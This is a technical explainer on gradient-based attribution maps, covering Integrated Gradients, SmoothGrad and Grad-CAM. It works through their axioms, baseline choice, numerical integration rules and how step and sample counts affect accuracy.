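# Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM: how they work and how their sample counts are set

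## What a gradient-based attribution map is and which settings it depends on

An attribution map is an array that gives each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a token in a text, a score for its part in one prediction. People mostly view it as a heatmap. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixel values, returns a number called the class score for each class in its list, such as "gazelle" or "fire engine", and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution work often uses the scores from before the softmax, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

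Gradient-based methods build the map from derivatives. The gradient of a class score with respect to the input contains one number per feature, which is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input, and Grad-CAM takes them at a layer inside the network. The simplest method, the vanilla gradient, uses only the derivatives at the input itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought it to deep image classifiers and argued for it by starting from a linear model.

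### Where the gradient works and where it fails

In a linear model, the class score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input. The products wᵢxᵢ of each weight and its feature's value, plus the constant b, add up to the score, so each product is that feature's contribution compared with an input of all zeros.

The gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments that yield a capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ after ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $10 in the second investment but only $1.05 in the first. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first contributed $105,000 of the final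 $115,000 and the second only $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints $1,000 for the last figure, which doesn't match its own total.) Gradient times input is the right tool for finding where the existing money came from, but not for deciding where to put the next dollar.

A deep network is nonlinear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near a given input with its first-order Taylor expansion. This is the linear function that best matches the network there, and its weights are the gradient. The approximation may be accurate only very close to the input.

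This can fail when the model's output saturates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, close to its limit of 1. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a gradient of about 0.034, so gradient times input is also about 0.034, even though the feature caused the whole increase. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a tiny network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, the feature responsible for the increase gets an attribution of exactly zero.

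The other failure is noise. Vanilla gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static with a faint object in it. Most image networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and the gradient changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) has a two-unit example that can be worked through with numbers. Let the score be ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂). At the input (1, 0.01), both units are on, the x₂ terms cancel, and the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, −0.01), the second unit is off and the gradient is (2, 1). The score changes only from 2.00 to 1.99, but the second feature goes from irrelevant to half as important as the first. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues saw the same effect in a real classifier. They changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see, and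 the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way, even though the network kept classifying the image correctly.

The noise in a gradient map may be an error, or the function the network computes may really vary that sharply. Smilkov and colleagues said that nobody could tell in advance which it was. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) give evidence for the second explanation in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. On three image datasets, they trained networks that differed only in how smooth the ReLU's corner was, and sharper corners produced noisier gradients. If the noise belongs to the network's function, then a method that removes it explains a slightly different, smoother function, which they count as a loss of faithfulness. This seems right, but it leaves open whether any particular bright speck matters to the network's decision.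 *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), published two months later, still treats the question as unsettled.

### Three kinds of setting

Most of the settings for these methods would not matter on a linear model. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) proves that SmoothGrad equals the vanilla gradient on such a model, since the gradient is constant and adding noise to the input doesn't change it. Integrated Gradients would need only one gradient evaluation. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the settings have to be chosen, and they serve three quite different purposes.

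**Defining settings** determine which quantity the method computes. They are the baseline of Integrated Gradients (the reference input where its path starts, often a black image), the noise level σ of SmoothGrad (the standard deviation of the noise it adds) and the target layer of Grad-CAM (the layer whose activations and gradients it uses). Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with a two-feature model, f = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct, and more computation won't make them agree. Changing σ also changes the quantity being computed. As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average converges to the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model,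 and each σ gives a different blur.

**Accuracy settings** only determine how closely the computation approximates the quantity fixed by the defining settings. The step count m is the number of points along the path where Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient, and the sample count n is the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad averages over. Higher counts bring the result closer to that quantity, while too low a count can defeat the method's purpose. For example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single evaluation at the input reduces to gradient times input, which gives 0.034 instead of 0.993 in the saturation example. Grad-CAM needs one backward pass and has no accuracy setting.

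**Display settings** determine how the computed values are turned into a picture. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on photographs, where an object may be darker or lighter than its background, but thought the sign carried information on handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients far above the rest and can otherwise reduce the map to a few bright dots on black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same clipping along with rescaling to the range 0 to 1.

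Display settings matter if the map is later scored. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, but taking absolute values does, since a strongly negative pixel moves to the top. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) report in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* that the vanilla gradient did worse in their localisation test when they averaged over colour channels instead of taking the maximum, and slightly better when they blurred its maps.

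Two common operations are part of an attribution map's definition, although they can look like display choices. The first is multiplying the map by the input. Smilkov and colleagues discuss this among their visualisation techniques and note that a black ball can never be highlighted if black is coded as zero, but as the investment example shows, the multiplication also changes what the map measures. The second is taking absolute values before SmoothGrad averages the gradients rather than after. Positive and negative gradients then no longer cancel, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

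Their survey ends with a reporting checklist that lists the display transform, the baseline, the path with its step count, and the approximation budget with its random seeds as separate items. Separating them is useful because when two maps differ, the remedy depends on which kind of setting differs. For example, more samples will reduce sampling error but won't remove a difference caused by the baseline.

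### Feature maps, patch tokens and data splits

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is large where the pixels match the pattern it responds to. These numbers form a grid called a feature map. Each layer has many filters, each producing one feature map, or channel, and the next layer's filters run over those maps. The maps get smaller in later layers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for a 224×224 image: 56×56 in a shallow layer, and 14×14 or 7×7 near the end. Each cell in a 7×7 map corresponds to a 32×32 block of pixels. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and late ones to objects and body parts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM's target layer is usually the last convolutional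 layer because the resulting map, though coarse, is more closely related to the class.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 196 patches of 16×16 pixels for a 224×224 image, and turns each into a list of numbers called a patch token. Its attention layers, which it uses instead of a stack of convolutional filters, then update every token with a weighted mix of information from all the others, so a token in a late layer may carry information from far outside its own patch. Many designs add a class token, which belongs to no patch and from which the network computes the class scores. Before a method made for feature maps can run, someone has to rearrange the 196 patch tokens into a 14×14 grid and decide what to do with any class token.

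Developers fit a network's weights on a training set, choose between settings on a validation set, and keep a test set for the final measurement. Anyone who chooses a setting using the test images will get an inflated score on them. This also applies to attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose the layer for their maps, and the chosen layer was different for each of three networks. For a task that required drawing a box around the object, they also tuned the brightness threshold separately for each method. The best value ranged from zero to five times the map's mean, so a shared threshold would have put at least one method at a disadvantage.

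### How people score a map

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two best-known faithfulness scores, deletion and insertion, which test whether the pixels that a map ranks high drive the output. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of importance, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

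"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas might be mistaken for a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the broader objection that a score may fall simply because the network has never seen anything like the damaged image. The shape of the map also biases the scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, so a method can score well on one and badly on the other for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

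A localisation score measures how well the map lines up with a region that people have marked. In the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named class or within 15 pixels of one, a margin that avoids penalising coarse maps. The test is easy to do well on. On the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC07, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, and the vanilla gradient scored between 76.0% and 79.3% depending on the network. On the more crowded COCO images, the centre scored 27.7% and the gradient 37.1% to 42.6%. A faithful map can also score poorly. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map will highlight the road, which lowers its score if only the car is marked.

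### Why there is no answer key

Explanations, unlike a classifier's predictions, generally have no correct label to compare them with, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's output. An attribution map concerns the second. For example, people can mark the tumour on an X-ray, but if every positive training image also had a small cross at the bottom, the network may have learned to rely on the cross. A map that highlights the cross would then be correct. Attribution maps are used to find such shortcuts because nobody knows beforehand which ones a network has learned.

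When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the method. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate the two from the side effects of altering the image. Attributions can also depend on the baseline even when the model is fully known, as with the formula x₁·x₂.

Artificial data comes closest to showing what a correct attribution map should look like. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and drew the backgrounds for every class from the same pool, so that only the shape could predict the label. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so any attribution to the background counts as a mistake. They then used these images to test the scores that rate attribution maps. Average Drop, a popular faithfulness score that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the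 network's confidence falls, agreed with the correct attribution least of all the scores they tried. On real photographs, it also rated a map that was flat grey except for two pixels about as highly as maps from genuine methods. The test is limited because it treats the entire shape as relevant, although a network could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner.

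## Integrated Gradients and the number of steps on its path

Sundararajan and colleagues had no correct map to compare against, so they listed properties that any attribution ought to have and then looked for a method that has them. They arrived at Integrated Gradients, which uses only the network's ordinary gradients.

### The path integral

Write F for the class score, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The method moves all features together, at a steady rate, from their baseline values to their input values. At a fraction α of the way, the network's input is x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline, these in-between inputs are darker copies of the photograph. The attribution of feature i is

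IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

or in words, the distance the feature travels multiplied by its average gradient along the way.

The tiny network from the previous section is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above. At the input x = 2, the vanilla gradient is therefore 0. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

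### The axioms and the proof of completeness

The first axiom is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The vanilla gradient violates it in the example above. A companion axiom, which later papers call "dummy", requires zero attribution for any feature that has no effect on the function.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which use their own rules to pass the score back through the layers, give the two networks different attributions.

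Linearity means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). To prove this, let g(α) be the score a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule, the derivative g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of the attributions.

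The proof still holds for a function with kinks, as long as the path crosses them only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where this condition fails, the function max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The whole path runs along the kink, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and the attribution is undefined. Software still returns an attribution, but if it takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, the result depends on how the network computes the maximum. All the credit goes to x₂ if the network uses ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Implementation invariance therefore fails here, although an exact tie along a whole path should be rare with real inputs.

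Completeness puts the attributions in the same units as the model's output, so Sundararajan and colleagues could report that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also implies sensitivity for this method. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so if only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

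In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing a finite number of gradients. Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and (apart from ties) implementation invariance still hold at any step count, because they hold at each point of the path. Completeness and sensitivity can fail, as in the ReLU example, where the method again gives 0 if it takes only one step, at the input itself.

### What the uniqueness result establishes

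The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is in a sense the only choice. It argued first that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then argued that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

The first half is false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the claim to a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. The theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative, but a network's score can rise or fall as an input increases. Their counterexample is a path on which a feature backtracks. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms but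 can give a negative value for a function that never decreases, which no average over the one-way paths in Friedman's theorem can do. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. With that axiom, every qualifying method is an average over one-way paths.

The second half also needed correction, because other single paths preserve symmetry and are easy to construct, as Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness among one-way paths by requiring, roughly, that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change. They also prove three other characterisations from different sets of axioms.

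So, by the repaired theorems, Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies all the axioms for a fixed baseline. Averages over several paths remain possible. The best known is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument was the amount of computation the Shapley value needs. An image of 100×100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

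"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also concludes that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method. That seems too strong, since two methods that satisfy the main axioms can disagree as much as they do on the minimum function. The theorems also don't help with choosing a baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the input's score rather than a difference between two scores. The baseline should also contain no signal, because any signal in it can show up in the map. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, but a map made with that baseline would contain traces of the altered microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet the two conditions, though Sundararajan and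 colleagues thought black might give cleaner edges.

For text, they set every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. No real text has all-zero embeddings, but training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero, so a zero embedding is a reasonable way to represent an unimportant word. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, instead use the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text.

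With a black baseline, black pixels never get any credit, even if the network recognised a blackbird by its colour. Multiplying a map by the input has the same drawback. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the maps from a black and a white baseline. Erion and colleagues (2021) consider both baselines unlike anything in the training data, and average over baselines drawn from the training images. Others have tried blurred images and noise as baselines.

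One recent test found that the choice of baseline made little difference. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides the integral further, giving a share to each route through the network's units. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the test followed the 16,384 routes from one unit to the score for "3" and compared a black baseline with grey, white and the average image. The strongest routes were mostly the same, with overlaps generally above 0.8. On a few images nearly all the signs flipped, because the unit's activation lay between its values at the two baselines, so one path raised it and the other lowered it. The test covered only one unit in a small network, and it ranked routes inside the network rather than pixels. Pixel attributions can still depend on the baseline. The background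 of these digits is black, so a black baseline gives every background pixel an attribution of exactly zero, which a white baseline generally doesn't.

A baseline can also change unintentionally. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions with a lower and an upper probability for each option. The difference between the two, called the width, expresses uncertainty, and they wanted to know which tokens cause it. In a small synthetic test, the input was a patient description that included a test result, and the baseline was the same description without the result. The two texts had different lengths, so they had to align the tokens, pad the gaps and keep the position settings of the longer text.

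In one case, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when the model processed both texts normally, but raised it by 0.003 when measured from the aligned baseline. The attributions summed almost exactly to 0.003, so they passed the completeness check even though they explained a different comparison from the one the researchers intended. The two measurements differed by between 0.20 and 0.54 in all four cases they tried. Running the model on the baseline before and after aligning it reveals the problem without computing any attributions.

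### Other paths

The attributions depend on the path as well as its starting point. In the earlier x₁·x₂ example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) split the credit equally. If x₁ instead moves from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, x₂ gets all the credit, because the gradient for x₁ is 0 while x₂ is still 0, and the gradient for x₂ is 1 once x₁ has reached 1. Completeness holds for both paths.

Researchers have mostly changed the path because noise builds up along the straight line or because the in-between inputs may be unlike any real input. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) steer the path to reduce the noise. Averaging over noisy copies of the input is also meant to reduce it, but leaves the path unchanged. To address the second problem, Xu and colleagues (2020) start from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpen it, which avoids introducing a black image. In text, a point halfway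 between two embeddings need not correspond to any word, so Sanyal and Ren (2021) choose in-between points closer to real words.

Expected Gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, draws a random baseline and a random position between that baseline and the input, computes one gradient there, and averages over many such draws. Achara and colleagues used it for their main experiments in 2026, with 512 draws for one model and three sets of 1,024 for the other. Because each draw also picks a new baseline, the average must converge over baselines as well as positions, so these numbers are not step counts.

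The path can also change only part of the input. Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, trained a network to identify which gene a laboratory had switched off, using descriptions of proteins and the cell's gene activity before and after. One of their paths changes the gene activity and holds the protein descriptions fixed, to show which requested changes in activity led the model to nominate a gene. A second path changes the protein descriptions and holds the activity fixed. They warn that the totals and signs from the two paths are not interchangeable.

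### Replacing the integral with a sum

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a right-hand Riemann sum. They divide the path into m equal pieces, take the gradient at the far end of each piece, and average:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1 to m

In the ReLU example with input 2 and m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 50 the result is 0.96, because 24 points lie below the kink and one lands exactly on it, where software usually takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0.

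Other rules place or weight the points differently. The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each piece. The trapezoid rule uses both ends of every piece, so it needs one extra evaluation, and it gives the first and last points of the path half weight. Gauss-Legendre quadrature spaces and weights the points unequally so that m points integrate any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly. The table shows the results of applying the four rules to the saturating curve 1 − e^(−5x) from the previous section and to the ReLU example, first with input 2 and then with input 3. The exact answers are 0.993, 1 and 1.

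| Rule | Smooth curve, 5 steps | Smooth curve, 50 steps | ReLU, input 2, 5 steps | ReLU, input 2, 50 steps | ReLU, input 3, 5 steps | ReLU, input 3, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand sum | 0.578 | 0.944 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Midpoint | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Trapezoid | 1.075 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

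On the smooth curve, Gauss-Legendre is accurate to three decimals with five evaluations, while the right-hand sum is still 5% too low with fifty because it includes the flat end of the path and leaves out the steep beginning. Any saturating function will have this problem.

The advantage disappears on the ReLU example. The midpoint rule and Gauss-Legendre are exact with fifty steps at input 2, but only because the kink is halfway along the path and half the points fall on each side. At input 3, the kink is a third of the way along, and Gauss-Legendre with fifty points is as far off as the plain right-hand sum. The trapezoid rule is less accurate at input 2 with fifty steps than with five.

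Where the score has a kink, its gradient jumps. The sampled gradients don't show where between two neighbouring points a jump occurs, so any rule's error can be about the jump's height times the spacing, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. For a smooth gradient, the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules shrinks with 1/m², and that of Gauss-Legendre much faster still. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off along the path. The errors from many small jumps partly cancel, so the result is usually better than the worst case, but the fast convergence expected for smooth functions is not guaranteed.

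*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) removes the need for multiple steps by leaving out the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every unit's value by the same number. No unit therefore switches on or off along the straight line from zero to the input, so the gradient is constant and a single evaluation gives the exact integral. Without biases, the share of ImageNet photographs whose correct class was among the network's top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. The method only works with a zero baseline.

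In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, in networks that take graphs such as molecules as input. This makes the score a polynomial in the input. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so with four blocks the score has a degree of at most 16 and its gradient at most 15, which eight Gauss-Legendre points integrate exactly. In their experiments, the error fell to the rounding limit of 32-bit arithmetic at eight points, while the right-hand, trapezoid and Simpson rules still showed visible errors at low counts. Accuracy on five datasets stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary network's.

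In their faithfulness tests on the same polynomial networks, ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points scored nearly the same as the exact eight-point version. The exact version needs less computation, but there is no evidence in these tests that its maps are better.

### The completeness gap and what it misses

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check it and add steps if it is too large. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap is exactly the error of the right-hand sum for the integral of g′, where g is again the score along the path. By the chain rule, adding up the right-hand sums over all features gives the average of g′(k/m). This average is the right-hand sum for the integral of g′, whose exact value is F(x) − F(x′). Their proof assumes a smooth network, but the same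 algebra works for a ReLU network wherever completeness holds.

A small gap is only weak evidence that the attributions are right, because the gap is the absolute value of the sum of the features' errors, and errors with opposite signs cancel. A large gap does prove that the attributions are wrong. For example, the function f(x₁) − f(x₂), with f from the ReLU example, is 0 at both the input (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Five right-hand steps give 0.8 and −0.8, which are both 20% too small in magnitude, but they add up to 0, so the gap is 0. An image has thousands of features with errors of both signs, so many of these errors can cancel in the same way.

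A better check is to double the number of steps and compare each attribution with its earlier value. With the right-hand sum, this requires only m new gradients, because the old points are also on the finer grid. One doubling can still miss an error. In the example, ten steps give 0.8 and −0.8 again, because one of the ten points lands on the kink. Twenty steps give 0.9 and forty give 0.95, so a second doubling reveals the error. With the midpoint rule, the first doubling would reveal it, because the attribution changes from 0.8 to 1.

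Achara and colleagues compared several such checks on their four synthetic cases, using Expected Gradients with baselines drawn from the training prompts. The token rankings at two sample counts had a median correlation of 0.995. However, the attributions differed by 16% of their overall size, and the gap between their sum and the required total was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a zero baseline, the rank correlation was still 0.98, but the gap was 0.64. They had set limits of 10% for the difference and 0.01 for the median gap. A stable ranking is therefore enough to identify the top few tokens, but not to say how much each contributed. When they switched to Integrated Gradients with more points for each aligned baseline, the largest gap was about 0.00001.

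### Published step counts

The counts that researchers report range from 20 to 1,000, and the tests behind them differ.

| Source | Network | Steps | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017 | Image, text and chemistry networks | 20–300 | Sum of attributions within 5% |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017 | Translation network | 100–1,000 | None given |
| Hesse and colleagues, 2021 | AlexNet | 128 | Average difference from the 300-step result |
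| Wang and Atanasova, 2025 | Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 7–8 billion parameters | 500 | Completeness gap levels off |
| Wang and Atanasova, 2025 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | Completeness gap levels off |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Small digit network | 64 | Gap, difference from 512 steps, and stable top ranks |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 512 | Completeness gap |

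Model size alone is evidently a poor predictor of how many steps are needed, even though the counts in the table seem to rise with it. The translation network of 2017 already needed up to 1,000 steps because, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, it is highly nonlinear. Wang and Atanasova tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four language models of about the same size, and one model needed twice as many steps as the others. They suspect that a difference in architecture is the reason.

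The number of steps needed depends as much on the test as on the model. On the digit network, the completeness gap was already below 1% of the change in output at eight steps, the lowest count that Liu and colleagues tried, so someone who checked only the gap would have stopped there. But with eight steps, all 16,384 routes came out at exactly zero on 179 images, and with sixteen steps they still did on 38. It took 64 steps for the lists of strongest routes to agree with the 512-step lists by more than 90% on the vast majority of images.

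The test of their vision transformer was weaker. For pictures of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% of the change in output at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps it was 0.05% for mailbags and 1.1% for convertibles, so the same number of steps gives quite different accuracy for different classes of image. These figures are also for the average over a class, where errors on different images can cancel as well as errors on different features.

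Hesse and colleagues compared the attributions themselves, which avoids the cancellation. However, they used 300 steps as the reference because the 2017 paper gave that as the upper limit, and they did not check whether 300 was enough for AlexNet. An average over all pixels can also hide a few large errors. Other studies tune the number of steps so that the attributions agree with a hand-marked region, which does not test convergence.

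How many steps are worth computing also depends on how the attributions are used. Wang and Atanasova gave only the five highest-scoring words of each question back to the language model so that it could revise its explanation of its own answer. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if an inserted word had changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention that word. After two rounds of revision, 36.8% of explanations were unfaithful with words chosen by Integrated Gradients, and 36.6% with words chosen by the attention weights of the model's last layer, which can be computed without gradients.

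## SmoothGrad, its noise level and its number of samples

SmoothGrad averages gradients at random points around the input instead of along a path, so it needs no baseline. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if derivatives vary widely between images that look identical, a local average is more meaningful than the value at any one point.

### The gradient of a blurred model

The method makes n copies of the input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every copy, computes each copy's gradient, and averages:

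SGᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ], for k = 1 to n

Here εₖ is the noise in copy k. The gradients keep their signs in this average.

As n grows, this average approaches the gradient of the blurred model, whose score at x is the average of F over all noisy versions of x. This is because when x shifts by a tiny amount, every noisy copy shifts by the same amount, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes in the score. The argument works for ReLU networks because a random point almost never lands exactly on a kink.

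Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the SmoothGrad map can be computed without gradients, as the covariance between each feature's noisy value and the score, divided by σ². The weights of a linear model fitted to the scores of noisy copies of the input therefore converge to the SmoothGrad map as the number of copies grows. This procedure is a variant of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to nearby inputs. A SmoothGrad value is thus the slope of the best linear fit over a neighbourhood whose size is set by σ. As σ shrinks to zero, this slope becomes the vanilla gradient, as *GLIME* (2023) also notes.

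SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, needs fewer samples than the linear fit. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on how many samples are enough for each method. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for the linear fit.

### What σ changes and what n changes

The earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose vanilla gradient at x = 2 is 0, shows the effects of the noise level and the number of samples separately. A noisy copy of x = 2 has a gradient of 1 if its noise is below −1, which puts it to the left of the corner at x = 1, and 0 otherwise. The exact smoothed gradient is therefore the probability that the noise is below −1, which is about 0.023 for σ = 0.5 and 0.159 for σ = 1. Smoothing rounds off the corner, and with the larger σ the smoothed curve is still rising noticeably at x = 2.

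The sample count n affects only the random error. The typical size of that error, the standard error, equals the standard deviation of the individual gradients divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact smoothed gradient | 0.023 | 0.159 |
| Standard error with 50 samples | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| Share of 50-sample runs in which every gradient is 0 | 32% | 0.02% |
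| Samples needed for a standard error of 10% of the exact value | about 4,300 | about 530 |

With σ = 0.5 and 50 samples, the error is about as large as the value itself, and almost a third of runs return exactly 0, as the vanilla gradient does. The larger σ gives a larger absolute error but a much smaller relative one, because more copies land on the rising part of the curve. The best n therefore depends on σ, and a count tested at one noise level may be too low at another.

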